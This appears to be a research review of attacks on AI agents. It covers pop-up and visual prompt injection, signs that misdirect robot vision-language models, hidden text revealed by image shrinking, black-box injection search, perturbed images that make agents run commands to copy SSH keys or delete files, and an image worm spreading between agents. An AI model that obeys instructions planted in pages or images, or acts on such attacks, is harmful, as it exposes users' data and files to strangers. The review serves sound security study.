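Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could both obtain the model and choose its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% said outsiders could choose inputs without having the model.

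Most respondents allowed outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 36% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, although 8 of the 11 query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed that many.

These answers support the sceptics on classifiers, but they are weak evidence about agents. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and they ran the survey in 2023, before agents that operate a computer were widely available. Attackers can buy access to the commercial model an agent uses, like any other customer, or download the model if it is open-weight.

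The people who run these systems may also miss attacks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* quotes practitioners who told interviewers in 2021, "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Models". They may have seen no attacks worth worrying about, or they may never have looked for any.

### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure this by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past detectors whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit a solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal in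 a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

The computation itself may be the cheap part. The Apruzzese and colleagues poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, who thought most of the expense lay in engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature. An attacker pays that cost once and can spread it over many victims. An elaborate method is therefore worth developing if

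N × v × (p − q) > C − c.

Here N is the number of agents that encounter the attack and v is what the attacker gains from each success. The elaborate method succeeds at rate p and costs C to develop, while the simple one succeeds at rate q and costs c. Suppose 10,000 agents see a listing and each success is worth $5. If the elaborate method works 60% of the time and the simple one 50%, the elaborate method brings in $5,000 more. If the simple one works only 5% of the time, the elaborate method brings in $27,500 more. The premise therefore depends heavily on how well simple attacks work.

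It also depends on what other defences the attacker faces. Facebook's spam filter, another case that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first ones stop attacks on a large scale, and few messages reach the last one, where deep learning helps most. Spammers get no immediate response and may not know which layer blocked a message, so they have little feedback for improving their attacks. Many of the agents studied so far pass a screenshot almost directly to the model, so an attacker has far fewer defences to get past.

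### Pop-ups

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested a method that people have long used against other people. The researchers added an on-screen pop-up that was made to seem part of the user's task and told the agent to click it. On average, agents built on five models from 2024 clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. They argue that it doesn't matter whether a person would recognise the attack, because agents are meant to work with little or no supervision.

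That average assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows what the user asked for and where the pop-up will appear. The researchers also tested attackers who knew less. OSWorld is a test environment for agents that operate a computer. The agents in the last two columns also received numbered labels on the screenshot and a text description of the screen.

| Pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, with labels and text | VisualWebArena, with labels and text |
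|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's actual task | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Guesses the task from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Shows a fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Repeats the task but doesn't give its own position | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |

The low rate in the first column of the last row is probably due to the agent's trouble working out where to click from a picture alone. Agents that are better at this might be easier to fool. The second row is more relevant to a real attacker, who usually has to guess what the user wants. The rates are shares of steps rather than tasks, because an agent that clicked on the pop-up stayed on the same screen and could click on it again.

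### Visual prompt injection without inside knowledge

Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew neither the user's request nor the agent's design. Their benchmark, VPI-Bench, has 306 test cases set on imitations of five online services. The attacker's instructions appeared in pop-ups on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in ordinary messages on the chat and email services. The table shows how often the agent completed the attacker's whole task.

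| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

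A visible instruction worked at least sometimes on every agent, and almost always on some. The difference between the two rows for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is hard to interpret because the computer-use version ran in Anthropic's own framework, which has extra protection, and also faced different and often harder malicious tasks.

An attacker who can't see the user's request can still guess what agents usually do in a given setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of the same kind of emails. An instruction to send something apparently fit the task better when the agent was already writing replies.

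Newer models resist fixed instructions much better. In *SIR*, Xiong, He and colleagues placed text in forum posts that computer-use agents read while carrying out 50 tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. A fixed instruction written by hand worked in 16% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on Claude Opus 4.8 and none on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When another language model wrote a new text for each task and learned from the failures, the rates rose to 54%, 24% and 28%.

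The easiest method has nearly stopped working on some models, but an attacker who adapts can still succeed without a perturbation. The test gave the attacker a lot of feedback, including the agent's reasoning and the result of each attempt. Someone posting in a public forum would not normally see either, though they could practice on their own copy of the agent. There is also some evidence that what an attacker learns from one model helps with others. Two strategies found on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.8 from 10% to 16% and 14%. Those gains are only three and two more successes in 50 tasks, but both strategies also helped on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

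### Signs that misdirect robots

Attackers can also use readable text instead of perturbations in the physical world. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs in front of vision-language models that controlled drones and vehicles. Their attacker cannot access the model's weights but knows its general instructions and can query it in advance. The attacker searches for wording and colours that work in many different pictures of a scene.

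The signs were tested in three simulated settings. In one, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was meant to send it to a crowded one. In another, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car to look like that one. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the signs worked in 71%, 82% and 91% of pictures the attacker had not used in the search.

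The team then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had an obstacle in front of it. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go forward in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 17.4% without a sign, 54.3% with a sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with a sign beside it. In one example, GPT-4o's response mentioned that the car might collide with something if it moved forward, but treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to proceed.

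The wording of a sign generally mattered more than its appearance. On the police car task, poorly worded signs never worked on GPT-4o, even with optimised colours, while well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 86.5% of the time. On the drone landing task, however, optimised colours raised the success rate of well-chosen words from 25.5% to 72.8%.

Cameras pose less of a problem for this attack because signs are designed to be readable from a distance. The faint perturbations on stop signs in 2017 largely disappeared when the camera moved a metre further away. A readable sign also gives the attacker more control than a missing stop sign does, since the attacker can use it to give the vehicle instructions. But the attack works only on systems that treat written words as guidance, and the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 are not known to be driven by such systems.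 Bystanders can also read the sign, but Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mixture of Spanish and English worked too, which would hide the meaning from some people.

### Text that people don't see

An attacker can hide instructions from people without using the model's weights. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) describes one way to do this, which exploits the fact that many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. The attacker's image looks harmless at full size, but instructions appear when it is shrunk. Trail of Bits, a security company, used such images to extract user data from several systems, including Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Other affected products included Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant and Genspark, an AI agent.

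The attack works because some methods of shrinking ignore much of the original picture. Suppose software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. If the method calculates the new pixel from only four of them, the attacker can alter those four and leave the other 12 alone. In simplified form, the attacker has to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to R(x + δ) = t,

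where x is the original picture, R is the shrinking step and t is a small picture with legible text. Szegedy and colleagues posed almost the same problem in 2013, with a classifier in place of R. This version is far easier to solve because shrinking is simple arithmetic. According to a talk description by AI Tinkerers, an events organisation, the tool that Trail of Bits built uses least squares, a standard method for fitting numbers.

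The attacker therefore does optimise a perturbation, but aims it at ordinary image-shrinking software that many products share. The main weakness of command attacks is that they rarely transfer to closed models. This attack avoids that problem because the model receives text it can read. The attacker has to know or guess how the product shrinks images, which is much easier than obtaining its model's weights. Unlike the malicious image patches, the same picture can work on models from different companies if their products shrink images the same way.

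SecurityWeek points out that someone working from a command line may never see the shrunken picture, and so may have no chance to notice the attack. Fixing this doesn't take a new model. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the image the model will receive.

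Faint text is an even simpler method. In October 2025, the browser maker Brave reported that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, could take instructions from text that a person would hardly notice in a screenshot. Brave found similar problems in other AI browsers. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that this was "not an isolated issue, but a systemic challenge" for such browsers.

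Brave had already told Perplexity in July 2025 about a related flaw, in which Comet followed instructions hidden in the text of a web page. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that Perplexity patched the browser within days, but a retest showed the patch was incomplete. Attackers can hide instructions in a page's text by making them white on a white background, because the agent reads the text directly. The agent couldn't see white-on-white text in a screenshot, so instructions hidden there have to contrast slightly with their background.

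Faint text is unreliable for the same reason. Repeat-After-Me found that text nearly matching its background stopped working on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Text that appears only when the image is shrunk can be as clear to the model as any other text, so it is probably the better method against models that need legible instructions.

### Whether gradients help at all

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared a gradient-based search directly with a simpler one in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026). They studied only text that an attacker places in an email, file or web page that an agent reads. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task.

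The white-box attack surrounds a fixed statement of the attacker's goal with extra tokens and uses gradients to decide which of those tokens to replace. The result looks like gibberish around a readable request. In the black-box attack, one language model writes possible instructions, another scores the agent's response, and the search continues from the best attempts. Each attack had one version designed for a single task and another for many tasks.

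| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| Gradients, many tasks | 24.1% | under 1% |
| Black-box search, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Black-box search, many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Qwen3-4B is a small open model. GPT-5's weights are secret, so the gradient attacks on GPT-5 had to transfer from open models. The black-box search was also faster. It took about 0.6 hours for one task, compared with 1.5 hours for the gradient attack, and 2.4 hours for many tasks, compared with 21.9.

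The low success rates on GPT-5 understate the risk from a persistent attacker. With four separate searches, the multi-task black-box attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations.

Hofer and colleagues also ran the gradient attack with random replacements. The random version did about as well, succeeding in roughly 33% of cases, compared with 25% with gradients. Attackers who can change only text seem to gain little from gradients, even with full access to the weights.

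In a separate test, Hofer and colleagues selected gradient attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded in 22–36% of cases on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for the attack built for many tasks. All of these attacks were built on a single small model, and the researchers acknowledge that using several might make them work better on other models.

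Part of the black-box attack's advantage came from the model that wrote the instructions. On Qwen3-4B, the attack for many tasks succeeded in 45.2% of cases when GPT-5 wrote them, but in only 10.7% when GPT-5-mini did. The comparison is therefore partly between an algorithm and a very capable model, which sometimes refuses to help. It is fair from the attacker's point of view, since anyone with modest funds can use both.

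The result doesn't carry over to images, where pixel values can change gradually. The malicious image patches and WebMirage achieved their high success rates using gradients. For closed models, though, the evidence from images supports the same conclusion as the evidence from text. Repeat-After-Me, which also relied on search and readable words, far outperformed every perturbation in the same tests.

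An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests they could make random changes and keep the best ones. The more successful attacks on recent agents all involve some search of this kind. It may still be true that real attackers guess, but they can now use software to make and check their guesses.

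### When a perturbation is the better choice

Perturbed images can compare better with written instructions when the attacker has the weights of the agent's model. In WebMirage's tests, the perturbed picture steered agents far more often than instructions hidden in page text, although text written for that task might have narrowed the gap. If a seller's customers mostly use agents built on one open model, the perturbation could be the better option under the formula above, especially once the seller can reuse someone else's tool, which lowers C, or once filters against written instructions lower q.

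The alternative to a misperception attack is even simpler. A seller who wants an agent to believe that a nylon backpack is leather can write "leather" in the description. This costs nothing and works on every model that relies on the description. It also deceives people who read the listing, which some sellers may want. But the lie is visible to anyone, and a buyer or regulator can use it as proof. A seller who perturbs the photograph instead can keep the description truthful and point to it if accused of deception.

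### What the lack of recorded attacks can prove

Real attackers do try to fool models. The phishing pages are direct evidence, and Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their own systems. Trail of Bits and Brave showed that simple attacks work on products people use, but both were running tests, so neither case counts as an attack in the wild.

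There is much less evidence about optimised perturbations. The search of the AI Incident Database dates from 2022, before agents were widely available, and Scientific American knew of no malicious image patches outside experiments in 2025. How much this absence means depends on how likely anyone would be to recognise and report such an attack. If investigators report each attack with probability r, the chance that k attacks leave no report at all is

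(1 − r)ᵏ.

If each attack had a 1% chance of being reported, a hundred attacks would all go unreported 37% of the time. If the chance were 50%, even ten attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report.

For perturbations, r is probably low because a perturbed photograph, unlike a malicious email, contains no instruction that a person can read. The user sees only that the agent bought the wrong backpack, which agents sometimes do without any attacker. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the exact picture, the screenshot in which it appeared and the version of the model that read it, and would have to rerun the agent with a clean picture. The seller may have replaced the photograph by then. Incident records are therefore likely to overstate the share of attacks that use readable text.

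Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this in 2023. They called the demand for proof a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a practically impossible proof, and asked for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. In one slide, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The case for simpler options therefore rests less on the lack of reports than on cost and success rates. These favour readable text against closed models, but the gap is much smaller when the attacker has the weights.

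## What a successful attack can do once agents hold permissions

The sceptics' remaining premise, that a successful attack has few consequences, was mostly true of the systems of 2018, because a person or another program usually decided what to do with a classifier's label. An agent acts on its own decisions, so the harm depends on what it may do without asking, and on how often an attack that changes the model's output also results in a changed file or a completed purchase.

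### The second look that an agent can lose

In many of the examples that Gilmer and colleagues examined, a bank teller, a court or a car built to cope with missed signs provided a second check. Each check relied on a different reader or other evidence, so fooling the classifier was not enough. The check also came while someone could still correct the mistake.

An agent that works alone can lose both advantages. The same model reads the page, decides what to do and writes the command, so a single misreading carries through to the action. An agent that sees only a screenshot also has no second source to check it against, whereas a car can compare a sign with its map. Some agents do read the text of the page as well, which may contradict a misleading photograph.

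Whether anyone can undo the damage depends on the action. A bank can reverse a card payment weeks later, whether a person or an agent made it. A deleted folder may still exist in a backup. But nobody can take back a private key once a stranger has a copy, or an email once someone has read it.

An attacker also has more outcomes to choose from. Altering a cheque could only change the amount a machine read, but someone who controls an agent's output can choose any action its software will carry out. For example, the agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked with malicious image patches could, by default, write and run its own Python programs.

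The hidden voice command that Gilmer and colleagues described would work only if the home assistant did not confirm it aloud. Users of many current agents can choose in the settings whether to be told about an action before the agent takes it.

### AgentHijack: 600 attempts on open agents

In AgentHijack, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often a perturbed picture changes the state of a real computer. They put the picture on two web pages they controlled. One was a project page on GitHub Pages, and the other imitated an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The picture was 700 × 500 pixels, with a perturbation budget of about 32/255, twice the usual limit in studies of agents.

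The user had asked the agent to do a harmless task, such as recording the installed version of Python. The picture was meant to make the agent open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and enter the attacker's command.

Five of the attacker's 15 possible goals involved copying private data, five altering files, and five deleting or disabling something. One goal was to make the agent copy the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, into a folder of the attacker's choice. Others were to make it delete a folder of course notes or stop the user's VPN. Liu and colleagues combined the 15 goals with two pages and four ordinary tasks, which gave 120 cases. They ran each case once on five openly available models, working inside four agent programs. They built every picture using the weights of the model it would attack.

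| Model | Model produced the target text | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The overall success rate of 20.3% does not describe any of the five models well. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, and the success rate for the other four models together was 11.5%. A model's text also did not predict whether the attack would succeed. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text every time but never carried out the attack.

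In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file into the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only that the program was installed might have noticed nothing. Such an attack is harder to spot than a forged cheque, which leaves a wrong amount in somebody's account.

The success rate somewhat overstates the danger to users, for two reasons. All four ordinary tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, so the attacker only had to change what it typed there. An agent comparing hotels would have had to depart much further from its task. Copying a private key also counted as a success once the copy existed on the same machine, although the attacker would still have had to get it off the computer to steal it. The deletions and stopped services needed no further step.

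### Where the attacks failed

Liu and colleagues counted 507 cases in which the model produced the target text, but the parser accepted the action in only 282. Some of this loss happened before parsing. The researchers had built the pictures on stored screenshots, and a live browser changed them slightly through rendering, cropping, compression and small layout shifts. In some cases the model produced the full command from a stored screenshot, but only clicked somewhere when given the picture on the live page.

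The first column of the table is harder to interpret because the paper lists the 84.5% among its live results but elsewhere describes the same measure as offline. If the rate comes partly from stored screenshots, the fall to 47.0% combines the effect of the live page with rejections by the parser.

The models also failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or garbled fragments instead of a usable command. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked in the wrong places, repeated actions and drifted from the task. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's request.

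Another 160 attacks failed after the parser accepted the action. The agent might type the command into the wrong window, carry out the steps in the wrong order or lack the necessary privileges. EvoCUA-8B had the largest drop at this stage, from 50.0% to 6.7%. It tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting.

Most of these failures seem to come from the agent's lack of skill rather than its resistance to the attack. An agent that types into the wrong window will also fail at the user's own tasks, so developers have good reason to fix the problem, and fixing it could make the same attack work more often. The results are inconclusive, though, because the larger Qwen model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one, and the main results omit how often each agent finished its ordinary task. Without those rates, it is hard to tell whether an agent resists attacks or simply fails at most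 of what it tries.

The attack also depended on exactly where the picture appeared. The picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was built for, but failed in all 96 attempts at eight other positions around it. A banner that pushed the page down might therefore be enough to stop the attack. But Liu and colleagues had built the picture for only one position, and WebMirage kept most of its effect when its picture moved, so other attackers could probably remove this weakness.

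### What agents may do without asking

The agents in AgentHijack passed accepted actions to the computer without asking the user to approve them. The most widely used commercial agents are more restricted, but the restrictions depend on the product and its settings.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Claude in Chrome, the company's browser agent. In manual mode, the agent generally asks the user to approve its plan or each action. In automatic mode, it reviews each action for safety itself, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes stops to ask the user. Automatic mode is the default in the side panel version that Anthropic is now rolling out more widely. In the third mode, the agent doesn't pause for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically.

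ChatGPT has separate permission settings for websites and for connected apps, such as email accounts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for apps, from asking before every action to allowing all actions. Unless another policy applies, ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions by itself but may need confirmation for riskier ones, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can sometimes choose the most permissive level for an individual app or account, but the standard menu for all apps doesn't offer it.

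On the web, ChatGPT can use a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can keep working after the user closes their own computer, and it stays signed in to websites for later tasks. By default it asks before visiting a new website, and it is designed to ask again before bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* also lists deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages as actions that need confirmation.

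| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking and filling in ordinary forms | Can proceed alone in the automatic and no-approval modes | Can proceed alone once it has access to the website |
| Entering sensitive information | Asks in every mode | Asks before sharing it |
| Sending a message | May proceed alone outside manual mode | Asks in the browser, but may proceed alone in an app set to allow all actions |
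| Buying something | Prohibited in every mode | Asks before payments in the browser |
| Deleting data | Permanent deletion prohibited in every mode | Asks in the browser, but may proceed alone in an app set to allow all actions |

Payments have the strictest rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that some US subscribers could let their agents pay by card, with a security check for every purchase and without showing the agent the card details. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reported that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI aims to give the agents more control in the longer term.

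Such a check lets the bank confirm that the right person approved the payment, but the user doesn't learn from it whether the agent misread a photograph or which better products it passed over. It does mean that a person can again stop the purchase, like the teller in the cheque example.

Messages are less well protected, even though a refund can't undo them. Anthropic's guide doesn't list sending messages among the actions that always need permission, but it advises users to stay close, or consider manual mode, when the agent sends messages in their name. On some Macs, ChatGPT can search a user's text conversations and prepare or send messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a list of product updates. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, have a narrower permission and can send texts only to their own user, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

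In a company, the person using an agent may not be the one who decides which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that changes to data need human approval by default, but whoever built the agent can configure this.

An attacker may still be able to make an agent break a rule in its guide. Anthropic prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages, which is what a visual prompt injection tries to make it do. If only the model enforces that rule, an image that fools the model may also get it to break the rule. Separate software that blocks a purchase would be more dependable. Both companies warn that their safeguards do not remove every risk.

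These documents suggest that it is much harder to get a commercial browser agent to buy something than to get it to click or fill in a form. Terminal commands are mainly a danger with agents that control a whole computer, such as the open agents in AgentHijack.

### How many agents one picture could compromise

A rough estimate shows how the success rate and the number of agents combine. The numbers of visits and the market share here are illustrative. Suppose agents visit a page with a perturbed picture one million times, and 2% of those visits come from the model that the attacker targeted. At AgentHijack's overall success rate, the expected number of compromises is

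1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.203 = 4,060.

The result changes greatly with the model. With the rate for Qwen3.5-4B it would be about 11,200, and with the rate for EvoCUA-8B about 1,300. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B it would be zero. (Zero successes in 120 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or roughly 500 compromises.)

These figures hold only if the picture appears in the right place and the agent can run commands without approval. If the picture is in the right place in one visit out of ten, and one in four targeted agents needs no approval, the estimate of 4,060 falls to about 100.

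Even 100 could be serious. Suppose the attacker manages to steal a private key from each of those computers, and 1% of such keys open a company's servers. The chance of getting at least one valuable key is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Aichberger and colleagues claim that even a success rate of one in a million would matter at scale. Rare successes add up only if the picture can fool some of the agents that visit the page. In the example above, the attack succeeds in about 0.4% of all visits. This figure is the average across all visits of a 20.3% rate on one model and a rate of zero on all the others. If the targeted model never visits the page, another million visits will add no successes.

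The result also depends on which users are counted. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and one in a million of them would be 1,200 people. But the 1.2 billion includes people who only chat, and ChatGPT runs on closed models, where perturbations have almost never forced the model to write an exact command.

The argument from scale is stronger for misperception attacks, because one picture can fool models from several companies. A misleading product photograph could therefore reach far more vulnerable agents than a command attack could. But each success would usually do less harm. For example, an agent might buy the wrong backpack, which its user may be able to return.

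### Pictures that spread from agent to agent

An attacker would not have to wait for visitors if agents passed the picture to each other, as in the worm that Aichberger and colleagues imagined. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already simulated a picture that spreads among agents, though in a much simpler setting than the web.

The agents chatted in randomly chosen pairs. In each round, half the agents each picked a picture from their own album and sent it to their partner with a question. The partner answered and saved the picture in its own album, which held ten pictures and dropped the oldest when full. For the attack to work, the software that picked pictures had to select the perturbed picture over the others, and both agents' models had to produce a harmful sentence when given it.

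The share c of agents that carry the picture changes from one round to the next according to

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) cₜ + β cₜ (1 − cₜ) / 2.

Here β is the chance that an agent carrying the picture passes it to a partner that does not have it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. β is divided by two because only half the agents receive a picture in each round. While c is small, it grows by a factor of about 1 − γ + β/2 per round, so the picture spreads only if β is greater than 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the number of carriers at first rises by 30% per round and eventually levels off at 75% of all agents. If γ rises to 0.4, the picture dies out.

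In a group of 256 agents, Gu and colleagues put the picture in a single album. By round 24, 98–99% of the agents were producing the harmful sentence. They also simulated one million agents, starting with copies in 1,024 albums to save computation, and nearly all the agents had produced the sentence within 27 to 31 rounds. By their formula, starting with one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, which is still fast.

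Several changes slowed the spread without stopping it. When albums held only two pictures, agents lost the perturbed one sooner, and it took about 23 rounds instead of 17 before 90% of them produced the sentence in the same round. Random flipping, resizing and compression made the spread less steady, but the picture still reached about 90% of agents when the researchers prepared it for those changes and used a larger perturbation budget. It also spread through a group split evenly between LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models of the time. The researchers had used both models to build that picture, so the test does not show whether it would work on a model they had not used.

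The picture spread easily in the simulation because every agent routinely sent pictures, so the attacker never had to get an agent to share one. The attacker had also built the picture for the models the agents ran, and the agents received it whole and directly rather than as part of a crowded page. Gu and colleagues also made almost all of the agents write a harmful function call, but the function was only a placeholder.

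On a real social network, the picture would have to reach enough vulnerable agents each time one of them shared it. Suppose again that 2% of the agents that see a post use the targeted model, and that making them share it works 20.3% of the time. Each shared copy would then need more than

1 / (0.02 × 0.203) ≈ 246

agent viewers for the picture to keep spreading. If only one in four of the targeted agents could post without approval, it would need about 985. Few ordinary accounts are likely to have that many agents among their viewers, but the number would fall quickly if many people ran agents on the same open model and let them post freely.

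## Which defences protect an agent

If agents need approval to post, a picture can't spread from one to another, however badly they misread it. The critics of 2018 had this kind of security in mind, since their examples relied on guards, bank tellers and cautious car designers rather than on a classifier that never makes mistakes. Most research on perturbations instead tried to make the model harder to fool.

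### How published defences failed

In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, evaded ten published methods for detecting perturbed images. For each method, they searched for perturbations that fooled both the detector and the classifier.

A year later, the two of them and Athalye examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which means that the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. For example, software might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search stops. But the attacker can keep the rounding and calculate the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. With techniques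 like this, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Aichberger and colleagues later used a similar approximation to get their malicious image patches past an agent's resizing step.

Adversarial training held up better. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

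minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

In each round of adversarial training, an attack searches for a damaging perturbation of every image, and the model then learns the correct label for the altered image. If the attack takes seven gradient steps, this needs about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. By Goodfellow's formula, this improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than about 16% of the inputs. We should expect some loss if Ilyas and colleagues are right about invisible features, because the model has to stop using patterns that help it on ordinary photographs.

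The same idea can protect the image encoder of a vision-language model. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and three co-authors retrained CLIP to

minimise the average over x of [max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²],

where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one. The new encoder gives ordinary pictures nearly the same features as the old one, so a developer can put it into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. The four researchers reported that subtly altered images could then no longer make the model write an attacker's chosen text.

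They used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, though, while most attacks on agents use 16/255. Nothing guarantees protection beyond the budget used in training, and training on a larger budget would probably reduce accuracy further. That could be a serious problem for agents, which have to read small print and tell similar buttons apart.

### What weakened WebMirage

Han and colleagues tested several countermeasures to WebMirage that need less compute. Some altered every product picture before the model received it, and others checked for signs of an attack. The researchers had kept only ordinary tasks that the agents could do, so the agents completed all of them when no countermeasure was used.

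| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise of up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise of up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Search for instructions in the page's text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with separate image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Check on the risk of each action | 100.0% | 91.9% |

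Only the strong noise stopped more than half of the attacks, and it also made the agents fail at about four ordinary tasks in ten. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a failed task. If it is k times as bad, and a share p of pages carries an attack, a defence is worth having when

p × g × k > (1 − p) × c.

The strong noise cuts attack success by 46.2 percentage points and completed tasks by 41.5 points. If a successful attack does no more harm than a failed task, the noise helps only when more than 47% of pages contain an attack. If a successful attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.9%. A bank might accept the noise in that case, but few people would keep using a shopping agent that failed so often.

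Blur was the only image treatment that had no drawback, and it lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. All of these figures come from images that Han and colleagues optimised without the countermeasure in place. The treatments would probably be less effective against an attacker who accounts for them when optimising the image, as Athalye did with changes of scale.

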